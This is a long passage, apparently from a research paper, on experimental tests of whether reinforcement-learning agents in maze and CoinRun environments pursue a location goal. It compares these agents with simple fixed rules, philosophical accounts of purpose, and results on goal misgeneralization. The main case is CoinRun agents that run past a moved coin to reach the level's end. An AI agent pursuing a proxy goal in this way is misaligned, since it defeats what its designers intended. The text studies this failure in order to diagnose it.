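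A one-frame policy can return to its course after a disturbance without remembering where it was going, although we would naturally assume memory in an animal that did the same. The policy chooses again at every frame, and its path looks persistent if its choices on different squares all lead to the same place. That is still evidence of a location goal, because such a goal doesn't require a stored intention.

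In CoinRun, the two versions of the test can give different results because characters in the same position can have different velocities. Cobbe and colleagues note that the original game painted the character's velocity onto the picture, but the Procgen version doesn't. Two characters can therefore look identical while one is standing and the other is in mid-jump at full speed. A policy that sees only one frame will choose the same action for both, and they will land in different places. To compare a displaced character with one that started there, the experimenter has to match their velocities as well as their positions.

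Some policies receive a stack of recent frames. If the stack holds four, frames from before the displacement can affect only the next three choices. A recurrent policy can carry information for much longer. At each step it updates an internal state, $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, o_t)$, from its previous state and the new frame $o_t$, and chooses its action from $h_t$. A mouse that the experimenter moved to C5 still has the state it built up elsewhere, while a mouse that starts there has a blank state.

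The two tests can then have different results. A recurrent policy that works out a route from the first picture and replays it from memory will reach the target from any start, but after a displacement it will continue with the old moves and end up somewhere else. If a policy has only ever had a blank memory in the bottom-left square, however, a fresh start elsewhere may disrupt its behavior more than a displacement does. The cleanest design compares three mice on the same square: one that started there, one that walked there and one that the experimenter moved there. Any difference in their behavior must come from memory.

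Shah and colleagues replicated the CoinRun result with a recurrent network, which would need both tests. A recurrent network may not use its memory, though. Cobbe and colleagues found that in most Procgen games, agents with a recurrent layer or a stack of four frames did about as well as agents that saw a single frame. They also provide a maze variant in which the agent sees only a small patch around itself, to make memory necessary.

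### Detours need a second route

In a detour test, the experimenter places an obstacle on the usual route and leaves another open. *The detour problem in a stochastic environment* (2017) summarizes a well-known version that Tolman and Honzik ran in 1930. Rats first learned three paths of different lengths to the food. The experimenters then blocked the shortest path and observed whether the rats took the next shortest.

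The same test is impossible in an ordinary Procgen maze, which has no loops and therefore no next shortest path. The game uses Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with every possible wall in place and considers the walls in random order. As *Chain-of-Sketch* (2024) explains, it removes a wall only if the cells on either side are not yet connected, and it continues until the whole maze is connected. This prevents loops, because a loop forms only when a wall is removed between cells that already have a path between them. Without loops, any new wall between connected cells cuts the maze in two, and *Chain-of-Sketch* adds one for this purpose.

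If an experimenter blocks C2 in the small maze, no policy can reach T from S, and a failure says nothing about goals. The experimenter first has to add a loop that bypasses the planned obstacle. Opening C4 does this:

```
     A  B  C  D  E
5    .  .  .  #  T
4    .  #  +  #  .
3    .  #  .  .  .
2    .  #  X  #  #
1    S  .  .  .  .
```

The plus sign marks the new opening and the X marks the new wall. The remaining route goes up the left side, along the top to C5, down to C3, and then to T as before. It takes 12 steps instead of eight. The squares next to S haven't changed, so the mouse has to respond to a wall three steps away by going up instead of right.

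A fair comparison needs an intermediate version, with C4 open but C2 not yet blocked. The short route still works there, and the start, the corner and the new opening are the same as in the blocked version. Without this version, the experimenter couldn't tell whether a failure came from the obstacle or from the loop, which is also new to a policy trained in loop-free mazes. For tests on many mazes, Procgen's game Chaser already has a method for adding loops. It starts from Kruskal mazes and removes walls until no dead ends remain.

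On this detour, the mouse has to move down from C5 and again from C4, and both steps increase its straight-line distance to T. It is useful to measure these steps separately because a policy that simply reduces that distance won't take them. The experimenter can place the mouse on each square where every shortest route begins by moving away from T and count how often the policy favors the correct step. This tests the policy at C5 even if it would make a mistake at S.

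Psychologists have long used tasks that require such moves. In the cylinder task, the animal sees food through a transparent barrier and has to turn away from the food to get around the barrier. According to *Fixed β-VAE Encoding for Curious Exploration in Complex 3D Environments* (2021), a large comparison of species treated the task as a measure of self-control, because the animal has to resist going straight for the food. An animal may therefore fail because the visible cue is too attractive rather than because it doesn't know the way around. Detour tasks are also hard for artificial agents. In a 2019 competition with 36 of them, the best entry solved 12, and the ten best entries averaged 12%.

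Because a detour is usually longer than the usual route, it gives the policy more chances to slip. A policy that picks the right action 90% of the time will complete the eight-step route without a mistake in 43% of runs, and the 12-step detour in only 28%. Mini and colleagues correct for length with what they call the normalized path probability. For a path of $t$ steps, with action $a_i$ on square $s_i$, it is

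$$\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}.$$

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is 0.9 for both routes. But the average can hide a step that the policy almost never takes. If the policy goes up from S only 1% of the time but takes each of the other 11 steps 99% of the time, the detour still scores 0.68. The probability at the square where the routes split should therefore be reported separately.

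### Layout transfer

In layout transfer, the broadest of the four tests, the experimenter changes the structure of the whole maze but keeps the start, the target and the rules of movement, and measures the success rate and extra steps as before. The mildest version uses new mazes from the same generator and mostly tests whether the policy has memorized its training levels. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do about as well on new levels as on the training ones. Langosco and colleagues used 100,000, so a good score on more mazes of the same kind would add little information.

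Mazes with different structures are more informative. Arghal and colleagues varied wall density from an open grid to a maze without loops, on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. Their agent chose the best action less often as the grids got larger and denser, even though its target was visible and its instructions were clear. A drop in performance on a new layout can therefore just mean that the layout is harder.

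To check for this, Arghal and colleagues also reflected and rotated grids, exchanged rows and columns, and swapped the start with the goal, all of which keep the grids equally difficult. They found no significant effect on any of their measures. For a policy that heads for the top-right corner, most of these changes would also move the start or the target. Only a reflection across the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right leaves both in place, and it swaps steps right with steps up. If a policy does much better on one version of the maze than on this mirror image, it is relying on a preferred direction.

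### Could the policy have passed at all?

A policy may fail any of these tests because it can't find its way in an unfamiliar scene. In an extreme example, Shah and colleagues flipped an agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. This doesn't show that the agent had a goal there. In a milder case from *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), an agent trained on randomized 2-by-2 mazes did worse the less a test maze resembled its training mazes.

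A capability control checks whether a comparable policy can pass the test. In one of their gridworlds, Shah and colleagues compared an agent trained on short episodes with one trained on the long episodes they used for testing. For the maze, an experimenter could put cheese at T and run the same detour with a network of the same design that had learned to find cheese in many places. One network in the series Langosco and colleagues trained would be suitable, since its cheese could be anywhere in the top-right 15 by 15 squares during training. If that network also fails, the detour is too hard to use as a test of the original policy's goal.

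The comparison network's task is easier in one respect, because its target is visible. Running the original policy with cheese at T helps account for this difference. If the policy makes the detour with the cheese but not without it, the walls don't explain the failure. The remaining explanations are that the policy was following the cheese or that the missing cheese disrupted its behavior.

Good performance on familiar levels is not enough as a control when the test requires skills that those levels may never have needed. Langosco and colleagues measured how often their CoinRun agents died or got stuck on training levels, and goal misgeneralization on levels with randomly placed coins. This is reasonable when only the coin has moved, but a blocked route may require new skills. The non-distinguishing levels of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, where pursuing the proxy goal is also the best way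 to reach the true one, have the same limitation. Failure on them shows that a policy is incompetent, but a policy that succeeds may still be unable to make a detour.

Runs in which the agent reaches neither target also need their own category in the results. Brown and Young put their agents in mazes with two objects and recorded, over 100 runs for each pair, whether the agent reached one object first, the other first, or neither before time ran out. Mini and colleagues report that their network sometimes steers the mouse to neither the cheese nor the corner. A study that recorded only whether the mouse got the cheese would count those runs as evidence that the network steers it to the corner.

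### Accidents, cues and misread obstacles

A policy can also reach a target by accident. In CoinRun, a character that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy would touch the coin if the coin were invisible. In another experiment, where a mouse chose between a yellow gem and a red line, they excluded runs in which the mouse could reach the gem only by going through the line. Shah and colleagues used an agent that moves at random as a baseline. In their gridworld with monsters and shields, agents trained on long episodes kept picking up shields after all the monsters were gone, but only about as often as the random agent did.

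A corner can't be made invisible in the same way because it is part of the maze's layout. One substitute is to test a network trained with its cheese in a different corner, using the same mazes and starting positions. Its success rate at T shows how often a policy reaches T while heading somewhere else.

When a cue moves with the target, it's hard to tell which one the policy is following. Smaller Procgen mazes have padding around them, so their top-right corner appears at a different point in the picture than a large maze's does. A mouse that still goes to the corner can't be heading for a fixed point in the picture, but it may be following the two outer walls that meet there. To separate the place from the cue, an experimenter can make two walls meet in a similar way elsewhere. With a network, the experimenter can also edit only the picture, for example by painting over a wall that remains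 solid, though a strange picture may confuse the policy in new ways.

The policy may also respond to an obstacle as if it were something else. If an experimenter blocks a CoinRun character's way with a wall like the one beside the coin in training, the character may stop because the scene resembles the end of the level, even if it could find a way around. Using obstacles that look like ordinary training obstacles reduces this risk. As a further control, the experimenter can place the same obstacle where it doesn't block any route to the goal. In the small maze, a wall at E1 only shortens a dead end and leaves the routes from S to T open. If adding it changes the mouse's path, the mouse is reacting to the sight of a new wall rather than to a blocked route.

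Arghal and colleagues used a matched comparison of this kind to test whether an irrelevant object affects an agent's choice of route. They built a grid with two equally short paths and ran the agent with and without a useless key on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67% of runs. An object added as an obstacle or a landmark could attract or repel a small policy in the same way.

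## Which tests can a fixed rule pass?

The compass rule (go right if the cell to the right is free, otherwise go up) got stuck in the first small maze where the route to the corner changed. That maze had narrow corridors, and the rule does much better on open ground, where it can look exactly like a policy that is trying to reach a particular location.

### The compass rule on a grid

In an open 10-by-10 grid with columns and rows numbered from 0 to 9, (2,3) is the cell in column 2, row 3. From there, a mouse following the rule goes right seven times, meets the outer wall and goes up six times. It reaches the top-right corner, (9,9), in 13 moves, the fewest possible. It also takes a shortest route to the corner from each of the other 98 starting cells, and from its new position if an experimenter moves it during a run. The rule supplies only two directions, but the outer walls bring every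 run to the same cell, so the rule gets perfect scores for equifinality and displacement although it contains nothing about a corner.

It can also pass a detour test. If the experimenter blocks column 6 at rows 3, 4 and 5, the mouse that starts at (2,3) meets the wall at (5,3), climbs to (5,6), continues right above the wall and reaches the corner, again in 13 moves. Getting past this wall never requires a step left or down, so the wall only changes the order of the moves right and up. The recorded path still looks like that of a mouse going around an obstacle to reach its destination.

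Two more blocked cells, (4,6) and (5,6), turn the wall into a pocket:

```
     0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9
9    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  T
8    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
7    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
6    .  .  .  .  #  #  .  .  .  .
5    .  .  .  .  .  x  #  .  .  .
4    .  .  .  .  .  .  #  .  .  .
3    .  .  S  .  .  .  #  .  .  .
2    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
1    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
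0    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
```

The mouse from S now stops at x, cell (5,5), with walls to the right and above. There is still a 13-move route from S that only goes right and up, but to follow it the mouse would have to turn up by column 3, before it touches any wall.

A rule that only moves toward the corner can't get out of the pocket. From (5,4), the corner is four columns and five rows away, a grid distance of 9. The shortest route takes 13 moves because the mouse must first go two cells left or two cells down, away from the corner, and make up those two steps later.

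This failure barely affects the usual summary scores. The compass rule fails from 18 of the 94 possible starts in the grid with the pocket, so its success rate is still 81%. Those 18 are the cells in columns 0 to 5 of rows 3 to 5. Its successful runs never contain an extra step, because a route made only of moves right and up is always a shortest one. In the more revealing diagonal mirror image, the mouse starts at (3,2), runs along row 2 underneath the obstacle, and reaches the corner in 13 moves.

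### Leaving the pocket with no target in mind

Passing a pocket test still doesn't show that a policy has a location goal, because rules with no target can pass it too. The simplest is wall following, in which the agent keeps a wall on the same side as it moves. The agent senses only the neighboring cells and remembers only its current heading. In a loop-free maze with one-cell-wide corridors, it walks along every corridor once in each direction, so it reaches every square, including the corner, in fewer than twice as many steps as there are squares. It would pass an equifinality test in any ordinary Procgen maze if the step limit were generous.

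The five-by-five detour maze, where the experimenter opens C4 and then blocks C2, shows how misleading the result can be. The mouse starts at S facing right:

| Version of the maze | Shortest route | Right hand on the wall | Left hand on the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual maze | 8 steps | 12 | 20 |
| C4 open | 8 steps | 12 | 12 |
| C4 open, C2 blocked | 12 steps | 20 | 12 |

With its left hand on the wall, the mouse makes the detour without a wasted step, including the two steps that lead away from the corner. It takes the same path when C2 is open and a shorter route is available, so it isn't responding to the obstacle. Only the comparison with the intermediate maze shows this, because 12 steps is just within the strict limit of 1.5 times the shortest path.

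Wall followers also fail in characteristic ways. They can circle an isolated block forever, and they walk past a target that has no reward on it. A policy that sees only the current frame cannot follow walls unless the frame shows the mouse's heading, because the right move depends on which way the mouse came in.

The Pledge algorithm, a method for escaping from mazes, combines wall following with a compass direction. The walker chooses a direction, such as right, and moves that way until it meets a wall. It then turns left and follows the wall with its right hand, adding one to a counter for every quarter turn left and subtracting one for every quarter turn right. When the counter returns to zero, it leaves the wall and continues right. In the pocket, this takes a mouse from (2,3) into the dead end at (5,5), back left to column 3, up to row 7 and then right to the outer wall, which it follows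 up to the corner. The run takes 17 moves instead of 13. The rule can leave the pocket only because it stores this one number, and it still contains nothing about (9,9). The mouse doesn't stay at the corner but turns left and follows the top wall, because the algorithm is designed to find a way out.

### Following light and following food

Other simple rules reach a target by following a signal that comes from it. In 1984 the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described imaginary vehicles, some with two light sensors that directly control the motors of two wheels. In one version, each sensor speeds up the wheel on the opposite side. A lamp on the left excites the left sensor more, so the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle turns left toward the lamp, speeding up until it hits it. If each sensor instead speeds up the wheel on its own side, the vehicle turns away. If each sensor slows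 the wheel on its own side, the vehicle turns toward the lamp and stops facing it. Braitenberg gave these behaviors names like aggression, fear and love to show how readily observers attribute a psychology to simple wiring.

A simple light-seeking vehicle stores nothing and senses two brightness levels. On an open floor, it approaches a lamp from many starting points, corrects its course after a push, and follows the lamp if someone moves it. If a sheet of glass stands in front of the lamp, the vehicle drives into the glass because the light still comes straight through. If someone switches the lamp off, the vehicle has nothing to guide it to where the lamp was.

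According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, the bacterium *E. coli* alternates between fairly straight runs of about a second and tumbles of about a tenth of a second, which turn it by 68 degrees on average in a thin liquid. It tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, so runs toward higher concentrations last longer. It can't steer toward anything, and it couldn't hold a compass direction either, because random jostling can push it off course by as much as 90 degrees in ten seconds.

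This requires a very short memory. *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describes how the cell compares the current concentration with that of a few seconds earlier, which it records in chemical tags on its receptors. When the concentration levels off, tumbling returns to its normal rate. The cell therefore responds only to changes in concentration, not to the concentration itself, as *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments* points out, so it doesn't store a place, a direction or the level it is climbing toward. Even so, Chatterjee, Azeredo da Silveira and Kafri (2011), in *Chemotaxis when Bacteria Remember*, describe how a population drifts at first and, over longer times, accumulates where nutrients are plentiful.

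Bacteria can pass detour tests that the light-seeking vehicle fails, if the walls block the chemical as well as the cells. The chemical then spreads from its source only through the open passages, so its concentration rises along a route the cells can take. If an experimenter closes one passage and waits, the gradient re-forms along another. The bacterium can therefore reach the source by climbing the gradient, without planning a route. A policy might pass any test in which the target emits a signal in the same way, which is one reason to run probes with the coin or cheese removed.

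### The Bug algorithms

A rule can also contain the coordinates of its target, but these alone don't get it out of a pocket. A mouse that knows its own position and the target's, (9,9), and always takes an unblocked step that brings it closer, gets stuck at (5,5) just as the compass rule does. It lacks a procedure for moving away temporarily without losing the progress it has made.

In *Path-Planning Strategies for a Point Mobile Automaton Moving Amidst Unknown Obstacles*, Lumelsky and Stepanov (1987) described two fixed procedures for steering a robot to a target and proved that they work. The robot is a point on a plane. It is given its own coordinates and the target's, and it detects obstacles only by touch. It has no map and can store only a few numbers. It can move straight toward the target, follow the edge of an obstacle, or stop.

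In the first procedure, Bug1, the robot moves toward the target until it hits an obstacle. It then goes all the way around the obstacle, turning left by convention, and records three things: the point on the edge closest to the target so far, the distance traveled since the collision, and the distance traveled since that closest point. When it returns to where it hit the obstacle, it uses the two distances to choose the shorter way to the closest point, goes there and sets off for the target again. If the straight line from that point to the target leads into the obstacle it has just circled, the obstacle encloses either the robot or the target, and the robot stops.

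The proof that the robot arrives rests on a chain of shrinking distances. The point where it leaves an obstacle is closer to the target than the point where it hit it, and the next collision is closer still. The robot therefore never returns to an obstacle it has left. Its straight walks also stay within a circle around the target whose radius is the starting distance $D$, and the model allows only finitely many obstacles to reach into such a circle. The total path is at most

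$$D + 1.5\sum_i p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the perimeter of the $i$-th obstacle within reach. The robot walks one full circuit of each obstacle it meets and at most half a circuit more to reach the leaving point. LaValle, in a textbook on planning, notes that the 1.5 would become 2 if the robot couldn't recall which way back was shorter.

Bug2 is less thorough. The robot follows the straight line from start to target. When it hits an obstacle, it follows the edge until it meets the line again at a point closer to the target where the obstacle doesn't block the way forward, then resumes the line. If it returns to the collision point without finding such a point, the target is unreachable. Bug2 is often faster, but around a maze-like obstacle that crosses the line $n$ times, the robot may follow the same stretch of edge up to $n/2$ times.

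A thin wall four meters long stands halfway between a robot and a target ten meters away, centered on the straight line between them. The shortest route is about 10.8 meters. With Bug2, the robot walks 14 meters. With Bug1, it goes all the way around the wall and then halfway around again, for a total of 22 meters. Both procedures are certain to reach the target, but a test that limits the path to 1.5 times the shortest route would pass Bug2 and fail Bug1. Lumelsky and Stepanov proved that for any procedure in their model, some arrangement of obstacles makes the robot walk about $D$, the straight-line distance to the target, plus the total perimeter of the obstacles.

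The guarantees hold under conditions that an experimenter can break. Obstacles must be closed curves of finite length that don't touch one another, and the robot must always have an error-free measurement of its position, which *Principles of Robot Motion* describes as perfect positioning. A displacement test can also break the procedure. If someone moves the Bug1 robot during one of its straight walks, it heads for the target from the new spot. But if they move it to a different obstacle in the middle of a circuit, it will circle that obstacle forever because it never reaches the collision point it has stored. It would pass an equifinality test but fail this displacement test, and the failure would be unrelated to whether it has a target.

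### Is feedback enough for a purpose?

Philosophers and engineers argued in the middle of the twentieth century about whether machines like these can have goals. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed that they can in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the idea grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The 1943 paper defines behavior as purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a final condition, such as reaching another object. A target-seeking torpedo qualifies, but a clock doesn't, because its orderly movement has no final condition.

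The three authors themselves found "can interpret" too loose, so they defined "teleological" more strictly. Behavior is teleological if negative feedback controls it, meaning that the object continually corrects what it does based on the difference between its present state and the goal state. A snake striking at a frog does not qualify, because the strike is too fast for the snake to correct it on the way.

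By this standard, the compass rule has no purpose concerning the corner, because it responds to the cell on its right and not to how far it still has to go. The light-seeking vehicle does respond to a signal from its goal. The Bug robot corrects its course using its distance and direction from the target, even when nothing is there to emit a signal. This bears on Israel Scheffler's 1959 objection that people search for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, which send no signals because they don't exist. A mouse heading for a corner after someone has removed the cheese is a similar case. The feedback account can cover such cases if the error is measured relative to a stored target, but whether the agent has a goal then depends on what it has stored, which its movements don't show directly.

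Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel focus more on the pattern of behavior. According to Bedau's summary of Nagel in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, behavior is plastic if it can reach the goal state by different paths or from different starting positions, and persistent if it adjusts to events that threaten to keep it from reaching the goal. Equifinality tests therefore measure plasticity, while displacement and detour tests mostly measure persistence.

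Many other systems also pass by reaching the same state from different starting points or returning to it after a disturbance. A thermostat returns a house to the same temperature after an open window or a hot afternoon. Some accept that this makes the system goal directed. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, count a house with a thermostat as goal directed with respect to temperature. But a marble in a bowl also rolls to the same point from every side and returns after every push. As Nagel recognized, if that is enough, nearly every process that settles into an equilibrium has a goal, and the term no longer separates goal-directed systems from other systems that do the same.

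Nagel replied that the variables governing a real goal-directed system's behavior must be independent of each other, which they aren't in the simple case of a marble and gravity. Bedau finds a counterexample to each of several versions of this reply. A pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature has no goal, although two independent variables govern it. Adding a magnet underneath doesn't give the pendulum a goal either, although two independent forces then bring it back to rest.

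Nagel later required that the system's own structure, not just the laws of nature, produce the balance between disturbance and correction. A steam engine's speed governor meets this condition because it stops regulating the engine when someone disconnects it. Bedau objects that a marble in a bowl meets it too, because the bowl stops returning the marble when someone smashes the bowl. He proposes instead that a system has a goal only if its behavior is of value to something. On this view, a marble in a bowl would become part of a goal-directed system if it served as an animal's organ of balance.

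This proposal, whatever its merits as a definition, can't help an experimenter decide what a policy has learned, because the mouse turns the same way at the next wall whether or not the corner benefits anyone. Ernst Mayr suggested that goal-directed systems follow an internal program, while marbles only obey physical laws. That distinction doesn't help either, because the compass rule is also a program.

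Lee and McShea give up the search for a dividing line and measure degrees instead. Their persistence score is

$$P = \frac{G/N - R}{1 - R},$$

where $G/N$ is the share of moves that go toward the goal and $R$ is the share expected from random movement in the same surroundings. Plasticity is 1 divided by the slope of a line relating path length to starting distance, so a perfectly direct traveler scores 1. *E. coli* in a chemical gradient had a persistence of about 0.04 over most of the channel, which means that only 52% of its half-second moves went toward the higher concentration. Its plasticity was 0.714 or 0.502, depending on where they drew the finish line. A person feeling for a hidden heat source on a metal plate had much higher persistence, between 0.08 and 0.47 at moderate distances, but a plasticity of only 0.176. Lee and McShea warn against comparing the two, because the set-ups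 were so different.

They also say that their scores can't identify a goal-directed system, and the compass rule supports this. Measured in grid distance, the rule scores 1 for plasticity on the open grid, and 1 for persistence wherever that score is defined. It keeps both scores in the grid with the pocket if bumping into a wall doesn't count as a move, because all its moves reduce the distance and runs that get stuck have no path length to include. But two of the 13 moves count against a mouse that finds its way out from (5,4). Measuring distance along the shortest open route would fix this, since steps into the pocket would then count as moves away.

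### What a pass means with and without a target

The pocket separates the marble from the Bug robot more clearly than any of Nagel's conditions, because a marble will never roll up over a ridge to reach a lower point on the other side. But the pocket doesn't separate the Bug robot from the Pledge walker, even though only the Bug robot stores a location. Both get out, and a record that ends when they first touch the corner will look much the same for either.

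The Bug robot therefore has a location goal, even without a map or a planned route. When it passes a detour test, the reason it succeeds also applies to other target coordinates and to other arrangements of obstacles that meet the stated conditions, so the pass supports a prediction about new layouts. The compass rule passes because that particular grid's outer walls meet at the corner and no pocket lies on the way, so its pass supports almost no prediction about other layouts.

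Extending the grid by two rows and two columns beyond the old corner moves the compass rule's endpoint to (11,11), while a Bug robot with the target (9,9) still stops at (9,9). A pocket test is also needed, because a policy that only steps toward (9,9) would stop there too.

Even a policy that stores a target coordinate can end up somewhere else. Lumelsky and Stepanov mention that a robot can use Bug to find the exit of an unknown maze by choosing a target infinitely far away. In a closed rectangular room, with a target far outside to the upper right, a Bug1 robot would hit the outer wall, go all the way around it, and find that the top-right corner is the closest point to its target. It would stop there because it couldn't get any closer. It would reach that corner from every start and get out of every pocket that meets the conditions, and unlike the wall follower and the Pledge walker,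 it would stop at the corner. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama require a meaningful ending like this one, along with a beginning and the correction of disturbances, for behavior to count as goal directed. But the robot's target is outside the room, and in a larger room the robot would go farther toward it.

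## Do CoinRun agents seek the end of the level or just run right?

Like the robot whose target lies outside the room, a CoinRun agent could end up at the end of the level because it tries to get as far right as possible and a wall stops it. It could also have learned to run right with no destination. The CoinRun papers give different descriptions of what their agents learned. Shah and colleagues call it a goal of reaching the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call it "move right", but in the same paragraph also describe the agent as going as far right as possible. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, write it as a reward the agent earns when it first reaches the right of the level.

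These descriptions all fit a run through an ordinary level. The table shows what each predicts for the changes researchers have tried. The rule "run right" includes any jumps and pauses the character needs to survive the obstacles.

| Change to the level | Goal: the coin | Goal: the end wall | Goal: as far right as possible | Rule: run right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in a random place | goes to the coin | goes to the end | goes to the end | goes to the end |
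| Coin in a random place, but invisible | gets fewer coins | no change | no change | no change |
| Permeable end wall | no clear prediction | stops there or comes back | goes through | goes through |
| Coin behind a character that is already at the end | turns back | stays | stays | stays |

The last two columns are identical, so the experiments can provide evidence that the agent isn't pursuing the coin or the wall, but they can't show whether it has a destination.

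### The moved coin

Langosco and colleagues used proximal policy optimization, a common actor-critic algorithm, to train their agents for 200 million time steps on the hard version of CoinRun. Each run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

Their agents usually ran past the moved coin. They also tested the network analyzed in *Understanding RL Vision*, which others had trained on the original version of the game. It too ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, unless it ran into the coin by accident.

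Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, a network with memory, and almost 100 million training levels instead of 100,000. They trained ten networks from different random starting values, kept the best-scoring version of each, and tested it on 1,000 episodes. When the coin was in the middle of the level, these agents also typically ignored it and went to the end. In the published recordings, the character still dodges monsters and obstacles, and the episode runs out of time without a reward. So the result holds for at least two algorithms and for networks with and without memory.

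Both teams also varied the coin's position during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing it randomly in just 2% of training levels (about 2,000 of 100,000) greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and went to the end, and higher percentages reduced this further. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level, and the resulting agents went for coins anywhere in the level. Under the theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a proxy goal can survive when only a few training levels separate it from the true goal, but in CoinRun a few made a large difference.

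These results show that networks of this kind can recognize the coin and learn to go for it. The agents trained only with coins at the end had never needed to. But the results give little evidence about whether a network could find an unusual route to the end. A character running right passes every horizontal position on the way, so to collect a randomly placed coin it mostly has to jump or drop at the right moment, and it has to turn back only if it misses.

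### Does seeing the coin change anything?

Langosco and colleagues estimated how often a policy that ignores the coin should miss it and reach the end of the level, based on how often a character would touch an invisible coin. Even the agent trained with the coin always at the end missed the coin and reached the end less often than this baseline.

That agent may therefore have been slightly attracted to the coin. But the measure counts only runs in which the character misses the coin and reaches the end. The count would also fall if seeing a coin in a strange place made the character get stuck or die more often, even if it took no more coins than before. The number of coins taken would be a better guide.

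Shah and colleagues tested their original agent with a visible coin and again with an invisible one, and its average reward was nearly identical. Since the coin is the only source of reward, the agent must have collected almost the same number of coins in both cases. They concluded that it got its coins by running into them on the way to the end of the level.

This is stronger evidence than the first baseline, because it uses the same agent in both conditions and measures the coins directly. The two results don't have to conflict, though, because the networks and coin positions were different. Shah and colleagues chose a horizontal position and dropped the coin until it landed on something solid, while Langosco and colleagues used any accessible location. One set of agents could have been weakly attracted to the coin even if the other wasn't. Any such attraction was too weak to stop most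 of the agents from running past a coin in the middle of the level.

### Why a trained agent gets more coins than a blind one

Armstrong and colleagues used a simpler baseline. They trained an agent the same way as Langosco and colleagues and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. They compared it with a blind policy, which doesn't use the picture and randomly cycles through three actions: right, right and up (a jump), and right and down. The blind policy got the coin 55.50% of the time.

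Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference of 3.63 percentage points. If the blind policy also ran on 50,000 levels (the paper gives no number), the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5913 \times 0.4087}{50{,}000} + \frac{0.5550 \times 0.4450}{50{,}000}} \approx 0.0031,$$

or about 0.31 percentage points. The observed gap is almost 12 times as large, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.0 to 4.2 points.

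But a real difference in coins needn't come from a difference in goals. To touch a coin, the character has to survive long enough to reach it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that their agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava and not to get stuck. If both policies are equally likely to touch a coin once they get as far as it, the trained agent only has to get that far 6.5% more often, for example in about 85% of levels instead of 80%.

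The trained agent could even be worse at touching the coins it reaches. Suppose the danger is spread evenly along the level and the coin is equally likely to be at any distance from the start. A policy that would survive the whole level with probability $q$ then gets as far as the coin in a share

$$\frac{1-q}{-\ln q}$$

of its runs. In the original Procgen experiments, blind policies completed about half of the CoinRun levels. With $q = 0.5$, a policy gets as far as the coin 72% of the time. A trained agent with $q = 0.95$ would do so 97% of the time. To match the reported scores, the blind policy would then have to touch 77% of the coins it gets as far as, and the trained agent only 61%. This could happen if random jumps sweep through more of the space where coins can be, while a skilled character takes a cleaner path.

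This example shows that the same gap of 3.63 points could come from an agent that is attracted to coins, indifferent to them, or less likely than a blind policy to touch one. It doesn't show that the trained agent avoided coins, because the survival rates are assumptions. Testing more levels would shrink the standard error but wouldn't help distinguish these three possibilities. Comparing the same agent with visible and invisible coins avoids the problem, because the agent survives equally well in both conditions unless the coin distracts it.

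The percentages in this paper also can't be compared directly with those of Langosco and colleagues. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different, and that one of the earlier paper's authors confirmed using a different baseline. One baseline measures how often an agent would touch a coin it can't see, and the other measures how well a policy does when it can't see anything.

The paper also has a commercial purpose. It promotes ACE, a proprietary training method from the company Aligned AI, and the ordinary agent is the baseline that ACE has to beat. An agent trained with ACE first explored 50 levels with moved coins without receiving any reward. From what it saw, the method produced two candidate reward functions, and a person chose the one that stood for the coin. After 100,000 further training steps on levels with moved coins, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of the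 test levels. The company calls this more than a fourfold improvement, but that figure compares each agent's margin over the blind policy (16.20 points against 3.63). The ACE agent got about a fifth more coins than the ordinary agent.

Armstrong and colleagues also looked at individual runs, which are more informative about the ordinary agent than its score. In one, the character has reached the right wall and keeps jumping against it, although the coin is visible on the ground behind it. Neither death nor a limited view explains why it doesn't get the coin. The agent appears to ignore the coin, but its behavior is equally consistent with having sought the end of the level and with still trying to move right.

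In another run, the ordinary agent stays on the left because there are monsters ahead, while the ACE agent jumps straight to the coin. The ordinary agent therefore doesn't always run right. A movement rule for it would need exceptions for danger, but these could still be fixed responses to what is on the screen.

### Through the end wall

An agent that stays at a solid wall might have the wall as its goal, or it might just be pushing against it. To distinguish these possibilities, Langosco and colleagues let the character walk through the end wall. They reasoned that an agent with the wall as its goal should stop there, or come back after going through. In all 114 runs in which the character reached the wall, it passed through and continued to the right.

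With no stops in 114 runs, the true rate of stopping is probably low. If the agent stops with probability $q$ and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no stops is $(1-q)^{114}$. This falls to 5% when $q$ is about 0.026, so the 95% upper bound is about 2.6%. The bound applies to the kind of agent and level in this experiment, and it excludes any runs in which the character died or got stuck before the wall.

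The first step into the wall is weak evidence on its own, because the agent can't see that the wall is permeable. An agent trying to reach the wall would also press right when it was just in front of it. Stronger evidence is that the agent kept going after it passed through, even though it could have turned back.

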